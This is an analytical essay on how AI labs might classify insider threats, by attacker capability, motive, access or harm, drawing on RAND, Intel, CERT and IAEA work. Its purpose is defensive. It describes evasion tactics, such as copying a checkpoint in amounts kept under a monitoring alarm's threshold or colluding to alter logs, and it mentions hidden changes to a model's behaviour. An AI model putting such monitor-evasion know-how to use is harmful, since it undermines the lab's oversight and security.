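If a rival company bribed the administrator from the earlier example to get the checkpoint, the operation probably belongs in OC3, which includes industrial espionage. If a large intelligence agency did, it is an OC4 operation, although the administrator's job, permissions and skills are the same. The lab may not be able to tell which one paid, even after catching the administrator. RAND explains that recruiters can pretend to be someone else and invent a cause that suits the employee. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hand over files to what they believe is a campaign to slow it down.

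The insider scores for the least capable attackers are hard to reconcile with some of the other evidence. RAND says that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives and threaten to stab them, yet extortion scores only 1 for OC1 and OC2. Both can be true if amateurs rarely want to take such a risk, or if threatening an employee seldom gets them closer to the weights. But then the low score depends on the attacker's willingness and the employee's access as much as on the attacker's resources.

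The problem is more obvious in the 2026 study, whose participants rated human intelligence threats, along with other risks from weaknesses in staff and procedures, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. The vectors they considered feasible even for amateurs included former employees and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this to defenders' human and procedural failures, which an attacker can exploit without technical sophistication. For example, an amateur with no budget could learn something sensitive by asking a researcher the right question at a conference dinner, because the researcher already has the access and expertise.

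This shows that the scale's usefulness depends on the asset. For weights, an adversary's resources seem to affect whether an insider attack succeeds, since the score for bribery rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3. For know-how, if a threat is highly feasible at all five levels, knowing the adversary's level barely helps the lab predict it. The result doesn't directly contradict the 2024 scores, because the two groups of experts answered different questions, about assets that leak in different ways.

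The controls also depart from the rule for assigning them, which, applied strictly, would put the main control against any vector feasible for OC1 in the first level. ISL1 adds no personnel measures to the basic security training it inherits from the levels for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead introduce structured exit procedures for departing staff at ISL2, and new-hire screening and monitoring for unusual behaviour at ISL3. This order may well be sensible, because monitoring employees is expensive and intrusive and a small lab has other basics to fix first. But the order must then depend partly on cost and disruption, since the adversary's capability alone would not produce it.

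RAND acknowledges that the order leaves a gap in the protection of weights, because the threat model for SL2 excludes insiders even though they are "one of the biggest risks" to a system at that level. A lab that follows the general advice to complete one level before starting the next could spend a long time improving its passwords, email security and software updates before it has an insider threat programme. Some SL2 measures would help in the meantime, such as logging sensitive interactions with the weights and tracking copies of them across the network.

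Ranking by capability works better at the higher levels, where the sponsor's resources make a real difference. Both studies place planted employees at level 4, and few organisations can train someone for years and wait for them to be hired. In the later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing know-how into compartments with cryptographic barriers between them, so that even a successful plant reaches only one area of research. They admit that such a person remains hard to detect, and at ISL5 they add government-style vetting as a more direct but still imperfect defence.

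RAND anticipated much of this criticism. It presents the single scale as a simplification with known limitations, meant for rough comparison, and says that the security levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It states each category's abilities explicitly so that readers can disagree. A lab should find the category that best fits the operation it is worried about, then adjust its defences wherever that operation differs from the description.

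This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the levels as a checklist. For an outside group, the adjustment is often small: a gang of 15 people with unusually good hardware skills is still close to OC3, and the lab can strengthen its physical security. Adjusting for an insider takes more work, because the lab would have to specify which systems the person can reach, what they can do there without a colleague's approval and whether they can switch off monitoring. The five categories don't measure any of these separately, so the lab has to describe them in terms of its own jobs and permissions.

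## The view that insiders should be sorted by motive

Some analysts group insiders by motive because motive affects what an insider is likely to do. RAND's scale puts a researcher who wants revenge and a researcher who wants to take their work to a new employer in the same category, OC3. Even if they have the same job and permissions, the first is more likely to destroy something and the second to copy it. These analysts rely mainly on a list of attackers that Intel compiled for its own risk managers and on Carnegie Mellon University's studies of real insider crimes.

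### Intel's Threat Agent Library

Intel's security staff began their list in 2005 because colleagues meant different things by words such as "spy" and "hacker", and spent much of each risk assessment arguing about definitions. Casey (2007), in *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks*, presented the result as 22 typical attackers, although the tables contain only 21. Each type has a unique combination of eight attributes:

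- **Intent:** hostile or non-hostile.
- **Access:** internal or external.
- **Outcome:** what the attacker hopes to achieve, such as theft, damage, embarrassment or a business advantage.
- **Limits:** how far the attacker will go in breaking the law.
- **Resources:** from those of one individual to those of a government.
- **Skill level:** from none to "adept".
- **Objective:** what the attacker does to the asset, such as copying, taking or destroying it.
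- **Visibility:** how far the attacker tries to hide the attack and their own identity.

Motive isn't one of the eight attributes in Intel's threat agent library. Intent covers whether someone means harm but not why. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) explains that Intel left motive out on purpose because it believed an attack for fame and an attack for money called for the same defences. Intel's analysts changed their minds after using the library to plan defences, and they added ten motivations: accident, coercion, disgruntlement, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organisational gain, personal financial gain, personal satisfaction and "unpredictable".

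Eight of the 21 types are insiders. Three of them mean no harm: the untrained employee, the reckless employee who bypasses safeguards to save time, and the partner who takes poor care of data the company has shared. The other five are hostile:

| Insider type | Description | Main motivation | Other motivations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgruntled employee | Current or former employee who wants to harm the company | Disgruntlement | Personal satisfaction, dominance, ideology, financial gain |
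| Government spy | State-sponsored spy in a trusted position | Ideology | Financial gain, personal satisfaction |
| Internal spy | Professional data gatherer in a trusted position | Financial gain | Ideology, coercion |
| Thief | Opportunist who wants money | Financial gain | Personal satisfaction |
| Vendor | Business partner who wants inside information | Organisational gain | Financial gain |

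An administrator who takes a competitor's bribe to copy a checkpoint is closest to the "internal spy" in Intel's classification. The "thief" has the same main motivation, so sorting by motive alone would merge the two categories. Intel separates them because the spy is a professional and the thief is an opportunist.

Casey also distinguishes an organisation's motive from the motive of the person who works for it. The organisation's motive determines the target, while the individual's strongly influences what that person does. In the bribery example, the competitor chooses the checkpoint because it wants to catch up with the lab. The administrator wants money, and may give up if the risk of losing a well-paid job becomes too great.

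### Rules that infer a type

*Threat Actor Type Inference and Characterization within Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mavroeidis, Casey and colleagues, 2021) turns the library into an ontology, a set of formal definitions from which software can draw conclusions. It replaces intent with motivation, which keeps the number of attributes at eight. An analyst enters the attributes of an attack, and the software lists every attacker type whose definition those attributes satisfy.

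One of these types is the "government cyberwarrior". To fit it, an attacker must have external access, expert skills, a government's resources and no regard for the law, and must be motivated mainly by dominance over someone else. The attacker must also try to damage, destroy or deny access to the asset, intending to cause damage or embarrassment, but can act with any degree of secrecy.

Mavroeidis and colleagues applied the rule to DarkSeoul, an attack in March 2013 that wiped tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and news organisations. They recorded the attacker as an expert outside group with government resources that ignored the law and caused damage to achieve dominance. This description satisfies the definition, but if they had entered each incident separately, the software would have classified the attacker as a vandal. The two types have much the same motive and aims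 and differ mainly in skill, resources and respect for the law, so the result here depended on capability.

Mavroeidis and colleagues also inferred the motive from the type of attack. This is reasonable for classifying a past attack, but it doesn't help a lab assess an employee who hasn't done anything yet. The library also doesn't cover a state-sponsored employee who corrupts training data, because its government spy steals information and its government cyberwarrior works from outside. A lab worried about this threat would have to write a new rule.

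### Carnegie Mellon's profiles

Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme has collected insider cases since 2002. Its database held more than 1,000 cases, according to *Insight into Insiders and IT*, a review of insider threat research by Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues (2018). CERT first sorts cases by crime: sabotage, fraud, theft of intellectual property and espionage. Its researchers then look for typical sequences of motives and events within each.

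*The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) drew on 49 sabotage cases from a study of incidents between 1996 and 2002. The researchers in that study had read case files, interviewed people involved and recorded details such as the insider's job, access and behaviour before the attack. Thirty of the cases contained enough information to model how events developed. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) used court records and media reports on 48 theft cases prosecuted in the United States. Specialists in psychology and security discussed the cases as a group until they agreed on the main patterns.

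The aggrieved saboteur is usually a technical employee who didn't get something they expected from their employer, such as a promotion or more freedom in using its computers. In the 49 cases, 84 percent of the insiders wanted revenge, and 92 percent attacked after a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute or demotion. Ninety percent received administrator rights or other privileged access when they were hired, and 59 percent were former employees when they attacked. In the 30 modelled cases, three quarters of the insiders had created ways into the system that their employer didn't know about.

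Moore and colleagues describe the "Entitled Independent", an employee who joins the organisation wanting to contribute, puts a lot of time into a product and comes to see it as their own. A refused raise or promotion may weaken their loyalty, and they copy the material when they are about to leave for another job. Forty-one percent of these employees had signed an intellectual property agreement. Fewer than a quarter tried to deceive their employer, probably because they didn't think they were doing anything wrong. Over a third took the material in case they ever needed it.

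The "Ambitious Leader" recruits other insiders to gather material for a larger purpose, such as helping a new employer or launching a rival product. In one case, a department head at a securities firm had his staff collect documents for a competitor. Over a weekend he submitted resignation letters for himself and all of them, and they started work at the competitor the following week. In just over half of Ambitious Leader cases, the lead insider had permission to see only part of the material and needed access to the rest.

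| | Entitled Independent (27 cases) | Ambitious Leader (21 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Started stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |
| Stole from their own area of work | 74% | 86% |
| Deceived the employer | 22% | 43% |

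The evidence is stronger for the saboteur profile than for the two thief profiles. According to a chapter of CERT's book on insider threats, published by InformIT, one pattern appeared in almost every sabotage case, whereas theft required two overlapping models. The theft profiles also rest on small numbers. The difference in dissatisfaction, for example, is based on about nine people in one group and two in the other.

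The saboteurs and thieves differed in access as well as motive. Most saboteurs had started with privileged access, but none of the 48 thieves relied on it to commit the crime. The cases therefore can't show how much of the difference in behaviour comes from the desire for revenge and how much from privileged access.

### Motive as one attribute among several

Homoliak and colleagues reviewed just over 200 works and found that existing classifications mostly divide insiders by whether they meant harm. They proposed describing each incident with six questions: who, what, where, when, why and how. Motive is relevant only to "why", so an analyst can record it without making it the main division.

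This is useful in cases of whistle-blowing. Homoliak and colleagues note that people such as Edward Snowden, who leaked secret American intelligence files, may act out of loyalty to their country or society while breaking a promise of secrecy. Their scheme still lists such people as malicious insiders, but only to classify the incident, and they take no position on the ethics. A lab could likewise describe an employee's leak of documents about a dangerous model without first deciding whether the employee was right.

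*Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used this scheme to choose attacks for a simulation. AI agents played the 20 employees of a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution for a simulated month, and some of them carried out attacks alongside their normal work. The paper lists the attacker, role, goal, target, frequency and purpose of each of the 15 attacks. Money is at least part of the purpose in 12 of them. Two of the thefts have the same goal, target, frequency and purpose, but a disloyal employee commits one and someone using a stolen identity commits the other. Sorting by motive would group these two thefts together, even though they need different defences.

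Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, leaves out motive. The taxonomy is for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Before testing a model, developers would describe the kind of attacker they have in mind for misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The description would cover six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon.

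Some of this applies to insiders. A researcher may understand a training run thoroughly without knowing how to break into a computer, so it helps to rate domain knowledge and technical sophistication separately. Time horizon matters too, because an employee can wait years for an opportunity. Money and infrastructure matter less when the lab supplies the machines. A lab would also have to rate insiders' access, which Zhang doesn't need to do because everyone who downloads a model has the same access to its weights.

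Leaving out motive makes sense for a released model, because its developer has little influence over strangers who have downloaded it. But an employer can listen to an unhappy employee, change their job, or remove their access before dismissing them. Why the employee might do harm partly determines which of these would help.

### What motive can predict

Casey argues that motive narrows the likely targets. Organised criminals generally take things they can easily turn into cash, while people who want fame ignore assets whose loss nobody would notice. At a lab, someone who wants money needs something a buyer will pay for, such as model weights or training code. An administrator who wants revenge could delete the checkpoints, which would earn them nothing but could set the lab back by weeks.

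A hardware limit on outgoing data doesn't stop an administrator from deleting checkpoints, which weakens the argument that capability decides whether a control works. The lab would need backups that the administrator can't reach, and it is more likely to think of them if it has considered revenge as well as theft.

Motive also helps predict timing. CERT's saboteurs usually attacked after a bad event at work, so a lab has reason to be careful when it demotes or dismisses an administrator. Entitled employees tend to copy material around the time they resign. Leaders often start planning earlier, so a lab has more time to notice unusual requests for access. Casey adds that a spy who believes in a cause may work quietly for years, whereas a vandal soon loses interest.

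Motive may be most useful for predicting what would stop an insider. Casey suggests that counselling could help a disgruntled employee before they do harm. It would do little to stop someone who joined the company to steal. Casey also warns that coercion can work even on executives and on staff who undergo regular security checks. Only motive distinguishes a coerced employee from a willing accomplice in the same job, and a safe way to report the threat would probably help the coerced employee more than stricter vetting.

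### Unknown, mixed and changing motives

A lab seldom knows an employee's motive in advance, and investigators can misjudge it even after an attack. When hackers stole files from Sony Pictures in 2014 and disabled thousands of its computers, the early suspects were activists or disgruntled insiders. Investigators later attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea. If Sony had based its defences on the early suspicions, it would have prepared for the wrong adversary.

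CERT's profiles don't solve this problem because the researchers worked backwards from known crimes. Every saboteur in the 30 modelled cases had unmet expectations, but so do many employees who never harm anyone. The theft cases also include only people the authorities caught and prosecuted, and those who escaped may have behaved differently. Both studies warn that their findings can't be confidently generalised to other cases.

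Motives are also often mixed. Intel's team started with four motivations and hoped that each attacker would fit one of them, but ended up with ten, plus labels for secondary and personal motives. Financial gain appears in all five rows of the table of hostile insiders, as either the main motivation or one of the others. An engineer might sell a training method because of debts, anger over a missed promotion and the belief that the work is theirs. An analyst who has to choose one of these motives could easily put the engineer in the wrong group.

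Motives also change during employment. INSA's *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*, a white paper from an American intelligence and security association, assumes that a loyal employee doesn't suddenly turn malicious. CERT's entitled thief likewise starts out wanting to contribute. In one of the theft cases, an employee looking for a new job met someone online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. She was reluctant to send confidential material at first, but sent more and more as the friendship grew. A hiring interview would probably have revealed nothing, because she didn't have the motive yet.

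### Why profiles produce false alarms

Even an accurate profile would pick out mostly innocent people, because so few employees commit these crimes. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, two of whom will try to steal model weights this year. A profile correctly flags 90 percent of the thieves and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. All of these numbers are invented, and the profile is probably far better than any real one. On average, the results would be:

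| | Will try to steal | Won't try to steal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 99.9 | 101.7 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 1,898.1 | 1,898.3 |
| Total | 2 | 1,998 | 2,000 |

The chance that a flagged employee is a thief is just under 2 percent (1.8 divided by 101.7), so the lab would investigate about 55 innocent people for every thief. For half of the flagged employees to be thieves, the profile could wrongly flag only about one innocent employee in 1,100.

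A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about 1.6 thieves and five innocent people, so roughly one in four remaining suspects would be guilty. But tests of motive are unlikely to be this independent. An employee going through a divorce might seem withdrawn to a manager and also start working odd hours, and so fail both tests for the same innocent reason.

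Searching for a single trait works much worse. A third of the entitled thieves CERT studied had expressed dissatisfaction. If 20 percent of the lab's honest employees had done so too (another invented figure), a search for people who had expressed dissatisfaction would flag about 400 honest employees and miss two thirds of the entitled thieves.

Automated detection has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues tested four detection methods on their simulated data and scored them from 0 to 1, with high scores only for methods that found most attacks and raised few false alarms. The methods averaged 0.83, compared with 0.99 on an older artificial dataset, and did worse when the test data differed from the training data. About a fifth of the simulated log entries came from attacks. The share at a real lab would be far smaller, so a method with the same error rates would raise many more false alarms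 for each attack it found.

False alarms waste time, and they can also give innocent employees a motive for sabotage. The saboteurs in CERT's cases often attacked after sanctions or disputes with their employer. An innocent administrator who learns that the lab has investigated them for disloyalty has a real grievance and still has access to the cluster.

### Using motive without screening employees

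Supporters of sorting by motive can accept all of this and still use motive to write threat scenarios. Casey says in the original paper that Intel's types don't represent specific people and that the library isn't for identifying individuals. TechTarget similarly says that CERT's theft profiles can't be used to trap employees but can help an organisation work out which jobs are at risk.

For example, a lab could write one scenario for each of CERT's profiles. In the first, an administrator who has just lost their job uses a hidden account to delete checkpoints. In the second, a researcher in their last month at the lab copies training code they wrote. In the third, a team leader who plans to join a competitor asks colleagues for designs from projects the leader doesn't work on. The security team can test its defences against all three without deciding whether any real employee is bitter or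 ambitious.

The lab can then base its controls on events it can observe. It could review recent downloads by everyone who resigns and close all of an administrator's accounts before telling them they have been dismissed. These rules apply to everyone in the same situation, so nobody has to guess at a motive, and a routine check is less insulting than an accusation. But the rules leave gaps, because only 56 percent of the thieves in CERT's study stole within a month of resigning, and an exit review does nothing about a spy who intends to stay.

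Motive plays a smaller role when used this way than it would if the lab grouped insiders by it. Once the lab has written its scenarios, it can use the same review of downloads for a researcher who feels entitled to the code, one who wants to sell it and one who is acting under threat, because all three can reach the same files and would copy them in the same way.

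## The view that insiders should be sorted by access

In *Defining the Insider Threat*, Bishop and Gates classified insiders by what they can access. They argued that being an insider is a matter of degree and depends on the resource, whereas most earlier definitions put each person either inside or outside a perimeter. If Bob has more privileges over a resource than Alice, he is more of an insider for that resource, but she may be more of an insider for another. If the concern is printed documents leaving the building, the janitor is an insider, while Alice and Bob, who both work remotely, are not.

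### Access as a set

*We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us*, by Bishop, Engle and colleagues, defines access precisely. Its smallest unit is a resource pair, which consists of a resource and one way of using it, such as (checkpoint, read) or (checkpoint, delete). The use can be physical, as in (server, remove). A resource domain is a set of pairs, and an rd-group is a set of resource domains that an analyst considers together, for example because an attack needs all of them. A person's protection domain is everything that person can do.

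Write P(u) for the protection domain of a user u, and R for all the pairs in an rd-group. The user group for R is then:

G(R) = {u : R ⊆ P(u)}

The group contains everyone who can do everything on the list R, whatever else they can do. Adding a pair to R either shrinks the group or leaves it the same size. For example, the people who can copy a checkpoint and erase the record of the copying are a subset of those who can copy it.

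On this view, insiders are grouped by access rather than job title, so a group could be everyone who comes to work after 5 p.m. Bishop and Gates note that people often have more or less access than their job implies.

One user is clearly more of an insider than another if the first can do everything the second can and more. Many pairs of people can't be compared this way, such as someone who can only read weights and someone who can only change training data. Managers then have to put a value on each set of resources. Bishop and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company that writes software for recording property ownership. Its managers fear that someone will tamper with the code, and they rate the backups highest because those contain every version:

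| Person | Position | Can reach | Seriousness of tampering (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | System administrator | Backups and servers | 75 |
| Judy | President | Backups | 70 |
| Kolya | Developer who works from home in Moscow | His computer and the servers | 60 |
| Natalya | Kolya's spouse | Kolya's computer and the servers | 60 |
| Angie | Janitor who cleans the machine room | Servers | 50 |

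Natalya scores the same as Kolya because she can sit down at his computer. She doesn't work for the company, so a list of employees would have left her out. Bishop and colleagues admit that the scoring is too simple. For example, they say a better measure would consider senior managers' ability to hire and fire administrators, which gives Judy power beyond her access to the backups.

### Authority and knowledge

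The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), a guide for nuclear sites, treats that kind of power as a separate attribute. It describes insiders by three advantages they can have over outsiders:

- **Access:** entry to the areas, equipment, computer systems and information that their work requires, in person or remotely.
- **Authority:** permission to carry out operations as part of their duties, and sometimes to direct other employees.
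- **Knowledge:** familiarity with the site and its systems, which may include ways to get around its security.

One of the three can be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters with little physical access to a nuclear site might still have the authority to issue a false delivery order to an outside location.

Two people with equal access can pose different threats. Suppose two engineers can read the same two-terabyte checkpoint. The first also approves requests for access, and could let in an accomplice or tell a junior colleague to move the file. The second helped write the monitoring rules and knows that an alarm sounds if an account copies more than 10 gigabytes in a day. The second engineer could copy 10 gigabytes a day and have the whole file in 200 days. Someone who didn't know the limit would probably set off the alarm on the first attempt. The IAEA warns of a similar tactic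 at nuclear sites, where an insider can repeatedly remove amounts of material too small for the instruments to detect.

A lab can include some kinds of authority in its access list, because the right to approve requests is itself a permission. Knowledge is harder to include, because permission records don't show who knows how the alarm works, and the lab can't revoke that knowledge.

### Jobs and powers at a lab

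To sort insiders by access, a lab needs to know which systems and data they could reach. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July, divides an AI data centre's computing environment into four zones. The computing zone trains and runs models. The data storage zone holds datasets and models. The access zone connects users, administrators and outside systems to the other zones. Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, manage identities and monitor activity, so it contains both the controls and much of the evidence of their use.

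The management zone also reaches below the operating system, because each server has a small control processor that can change its startup settings and install firmware. According to Guo and Tomlinson, malicious firmware can bypass many security controls and survive a complete reinstall of the software.

Guo and Tomlinson list employees, contractors and administrators as possible insider threats, but they leave personnel outside the scope of the draft and don't assign powers to jobs. The following table assigns powers to jobs at an imaginary lab. "Yes" means the job requires the power. "Indirect" means the job doesn't require it, but the person could probably obtain it by misusing a power they have.

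| Job | Read weights | Change training code | Change training data | Administer the cluster | Touch hardware | Alter logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Yes | Yes | Indirect | No | No | No |
| Interpretability researcher (studies a model's inner workings) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Data engineer | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cluster administrator | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Yes | No | Indirect |
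| Data-centre technician | Indirect | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Logging engineer | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

For example, the administrator could grant their own account permission to read the weights, and the technician could tamper with a server that processes them.

Only two of the six jobs require reading the weights, but four make it possible. A theft that leaves no record requires the power to both read weights and alter logs. No job officially includes both powers, but the administrator could obtain them. A lab worried about this kind of theft therefore has a good reason to write a separate scenario for administrators.

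RAND's scale puts the administrator and the technician in the same category, but moves the administrator up a category if a large intelligence agency pays the bribe. The table puts the two jobs in separate rows and keeps the administrator in the same row whoever pays.

### Sensitivity levels for staff

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), which is designed to defend against OC5 operations, would assign each member of a lab's staff one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The level depends on the person's access to critical infrastructure and to "covered models", the models the lab considers capable enough to need SL5 protection.

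Vetting starts with baseline checks at SenL-1 and rises to verified interviews with the person and their references at SenL-4 and SenL-5. Monitoring increases from periodic checks to intensive observation of how someone uses the most restricted systems. Everyone signs at least a standard confidentiality agreement, and those with the most sensitive access also accept special rules for handling the assets and restrictions on what they do after leaving. Two people must approve critical operations on covered models.

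The IAEA applies the same principle to rechecking people during their employment. It recommends more frequent and thorough checks for network administrators than for human resources staff.

The levels work better for deciding how carefully to vet someone than for writing threat scenarios. Thiergart and colleagues require SenL-5 clearance to enter a "Red Zone" unescorted, meaning an area where protected information may be present. They also place all the protected network's hardware, and every location from which people can use the network, inside Red Zones. Taken literally, these rules would put most research staff in the top level, along with administrators and technicians. These people may all need the same interview, but the table above shows that their powers have little in common.

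The network's design separates insiders more finely. Only systems inside isolated areas called Weight Enclaves have direct access to covered models, so a researcher elsewhere on the network can run experiments but cannot read the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed definitions of the levels to a separate document. They also leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough for SL5 without the government's help.

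### What a lab can observe and change

The main argument for sorting insiders by access is that a lab can observe it, without guessing whether an administrator is bitter or how much money a sponsor has. Bishop and Gates describe two ways to read the access records. A lab can start with a person and list what they can do, or start with a resource and list who can reach it. Both lists also help after an incident. If a checkpoint leaks, investigators can draw their first suspects from the list of people who could reach it. If they already know whose account the thief used, they can look up what else the thief could have taken.

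A lab can also change access directly. Suppose two of its 2,000 employees would steal the weights if they could, and 40 employees have permission to copy them. If the two are equally likely to be anyone on the staff, there is about a 4 percent chance that at least one of them has that permission. Reducing the 40 to 10 lowers the chance to about 1 percent, and the lab doesn't have to identify or accuse anyone. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a spy would try to get one of the ten jobs. But the smaller group would also be easier to vet and monitor.

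Technology can remove access that a job makes possible but doesn't require. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing, in which a processor handles data inside a protected environment that even the data centre's operators can't read. If it worked as intended, the administrator's access to the weights would change from "indirect" to "no". The technician's access might not change, because the makers of commercial systems exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, as Thiergart and colleagues point out.

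Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, also classify adversaries by their position in the system instead of their identity. They use three positions: someone who can influence the system's suppliers, someone who can only send requests to the finished model, and an insider with authorised access to data. They don't estimate adversaries' intentions. They assume that an adversary in the right position can try an attack repeatedly, and they score the attack's feasibility from 0 to 3, given the controls in place.

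Sorting insiders by access lets two assessors with the same evidence and scoring rules reach the same result, which is difficult when they have to judge motives. But a single insider position is too broad for a lab. It is defined to cover people who can read or manipulate data, so it fits a data engineer well but barely fits a technician.

An access list ranks people by how much damage they could do, not by how likely they are to do it. The original proposal by Bishop and colleagues left motive to "non-technical investigation". Two years later, *A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2010) combined the ranking with psychological indicators of who might act inappropriately.

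### Changing permissions

A list of who has access to what goes out of date quickly. Researchers join new projects, engineers get emergency permissions during a failed training run, and people leave. Bishop and colleagues give the example of former employees whose accounts still work, and concede that a large company with high turnover may not be able to remove privileges immediately.

Changes in permissions can make a list of names out of date, but they are less of a problem for a set of scenarios. "Someone who can read weights and alter logs" remains a useful description when the people who fit it change, and software can update the group whenever a permission changes. The lab has to write a new scenario only when a new combination of powers appears, such as when it gives training engineers the right to alter logs so that they can fix faults faster.

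### Access that nobody granted

A more serious objection is that permission records show only the access a lab meant to give. Bishop and colleagues distinguish four layers of policy:

1. The ideal policy, which specifies who may do what and for what purpose.
2. The part of it that a computer system could enforce.
3. The rules that administrators have configured.
4. What people can actually do.

An insider threat exists wherever a lower layer, such as a computer's access controls, lets someone do more than a higher layer, such as the organization's policy, allows. For example, a hospital may want only Yasmin to read medical records, and only when she is treating patients. Its computer can check that a request comes from Yasmin's account, but not that Yasmin is the person typing or that she is treating anyone.

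Physical access creates similar gaps. A janitor who finds an account's password under a keyboard gains all of that account's access. In San Diego County in 2006, some supervisors of poll workers took electronic voting machines home before an election, sometimes for more than a week, and their families could have reached the machines without any election official's permission. Some insiders create the gap themselves. Most of the saboteurs in the cases CERT modelled built ways into the system that their employers didn't know about.

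Bishop and colleagues therefore count possible access as well as authorised access. An analyst starts with a list of known users and adds everyone who could gain access through them, then through those people, and so on. They say that finding every such person is infeasible in most realistic situations, partly because it means prying into employees' lives. They partly solve this by adding a placeholder to the list, such as "anyone whose malicious software an employee might download".

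The analyst still has to decide how difficult a route can be before it no longer counts. Counting every conceivable route would make almost everyone an insider with respect to almost everything, while counting only official permissions would class the administrator in the table as unable to read the weights. Whether a route counts also depends partly on the person's skill. A technician who can write firmware may be able to reach the weights, while one with the same badge who works on the same servers but can only replace disks probably can't. Sorting by access therefore still requires the analyst to judge capability, but only whether a particular person could take a particular step.

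### Collusion

Insiders can also combine their access. If a and b work together, they can do at least everything that either could do alone:

P(a) ∪ P(b) ⊆ P(a and b together)

The theft that leaves no record requires R = {(weights, read), (logs, alter)}. The interpretability researcher has only the first pair and the logging engineer has only the second, so neither belongs to the user group for R. Together they have both pairs and can carry out the theft, which a lab would miss if it checked its staff one at a time.

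An insider could realistically gain access through colleagues. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, insiders regularly conspire in thefts outside the nuclear industry. The insiders CERT calls "Ambitious Leaders" recruited colleagues, in about half of cases because they couldn't access all the material themselves. A manager may not need a willing accomplice, since a subordinate might carry out an instruction without knowing its purpose.

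Checking every combination of people isn't practical, because a staff of 2,000 contains 1,999,000 pairs and far more groups of three. Sorting by access makes the task much smaller, because the six jobs in the table form only 15 pairs of different jobs. The IAEA still considers it difficult to write enough collusion scenarios, given the many combinations of access, authority and knowledge. It suggests that a site could instead evaluate the measures that make collusion harder, such as surveillance and dividing work and information into separate compartments.

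Two people with identical access can gain by colluding if an action requires two people. Otherwise, colluding seems to add nothing, since their combined access is the same as what each already has. If a lab requires two approvals to copy a checkpoint, any two approvers can copy it together, though neither could alone. Their joint access is then larger than the union of what each can do individually. With ten approvers, 45 different pairs could make the copy.

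The IAEA's advice on the two-person rule addresses this weakness by requiring both people to understand the work well enough to recognise an unauthorised action. An approver who can't read a command can't tell whether to reject it. Managers should also change the pairs regularly, since people who have worked together for a long time become complacent. Rotation also makes conspiracy harder. If a thief is one of ten approvers and the lab assigns partners at random, a thief with one accomplice has a one in nine chance of being paired with that person for a particular copy.

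A lab has to decide which threats concern it before it can list the access that matters. The managers in the property-records example were concerned about tampering, so they listed the people who could alter, remove or destroy the backups. If they had been concerned about theft, they would also have needed to list everyone who could read them.

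## The view that insiders should be sorted by the harm they do

Some analysts sort insiders by the harm they do, because a list of permissions shows what each insider could do but not which of those acts a lab most wants to prevent. They would separate an engineer who copies model weights from one who corrupts training data, even if the two have the same job, permissions and grudge. The harm also determines what the lab has to do afterwards. It can recover from sabotage by going back to an earlier checkpoint and training again, but this doesn't help after a theft, which leaves the lab's own copy of the weights intact.

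### Four classes of harm

Security specialists usually divide harm to information into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In *AI Integrity*, a report for IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply these terms to AI. A loss of confidentiality means secrets get out. A loss of integrity means someone has made unauthorized changes to a model, its data or the machines that run it. A loss of availability means a system doesn't work when people need it.

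Theft of weights or know-how is a loss of confidentiality, and a hidden change to a model's behaviour is a loss of integrity. Sabotage of training can be a loss of integrity or availability, since an insider might corrupt the data or simply stop the run. Unauthorised use fits none of the three very well. A researcher who secretly runs the lab's model for a private business may leave it secret, unaltered and available to everyone else. A lab can cover all of these cases with four classes:

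| Harm | How long it lasts | How visible it is | Whether the lab can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or know-how | The thief can keep the copy indefinitely | Low, because nothing goes missing | Rarely, though know-how loses value as the field advances |
| Sabotage of training | Until engineers find the cause | High if the run fails, lower if the model just learns badly | Usually, from a sound checkpoint, at the cost of repeating the work |
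| Hidden change to a model's behaviour | Until someone finds it, possibly after the lab has built other models from the first | Very low, because the attacker wants it to stay hidden | The lab can replace the model but may not be able to undo what it did |
| Unauthorised use of models or computing power | As long as the access lasts | Moderate, because use normally leaves records | The lab can end the access but can't recover the computing time |

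These properties affect each other, because sabotage that goes unnoticed for longer can do more damage and become harder to reverse. Suppose a training run costs $500,000 a day in computing time (an invented figure) and an insider corrupts it. If engineers notice after two days and return to the last sound checkpoint, the lab loses about $1 million. If they notice after 30 days, it loses $15 million. If the lab keeps checkpoints for only two weeks, it has no sound one left by then and must restart the run from the beginning.

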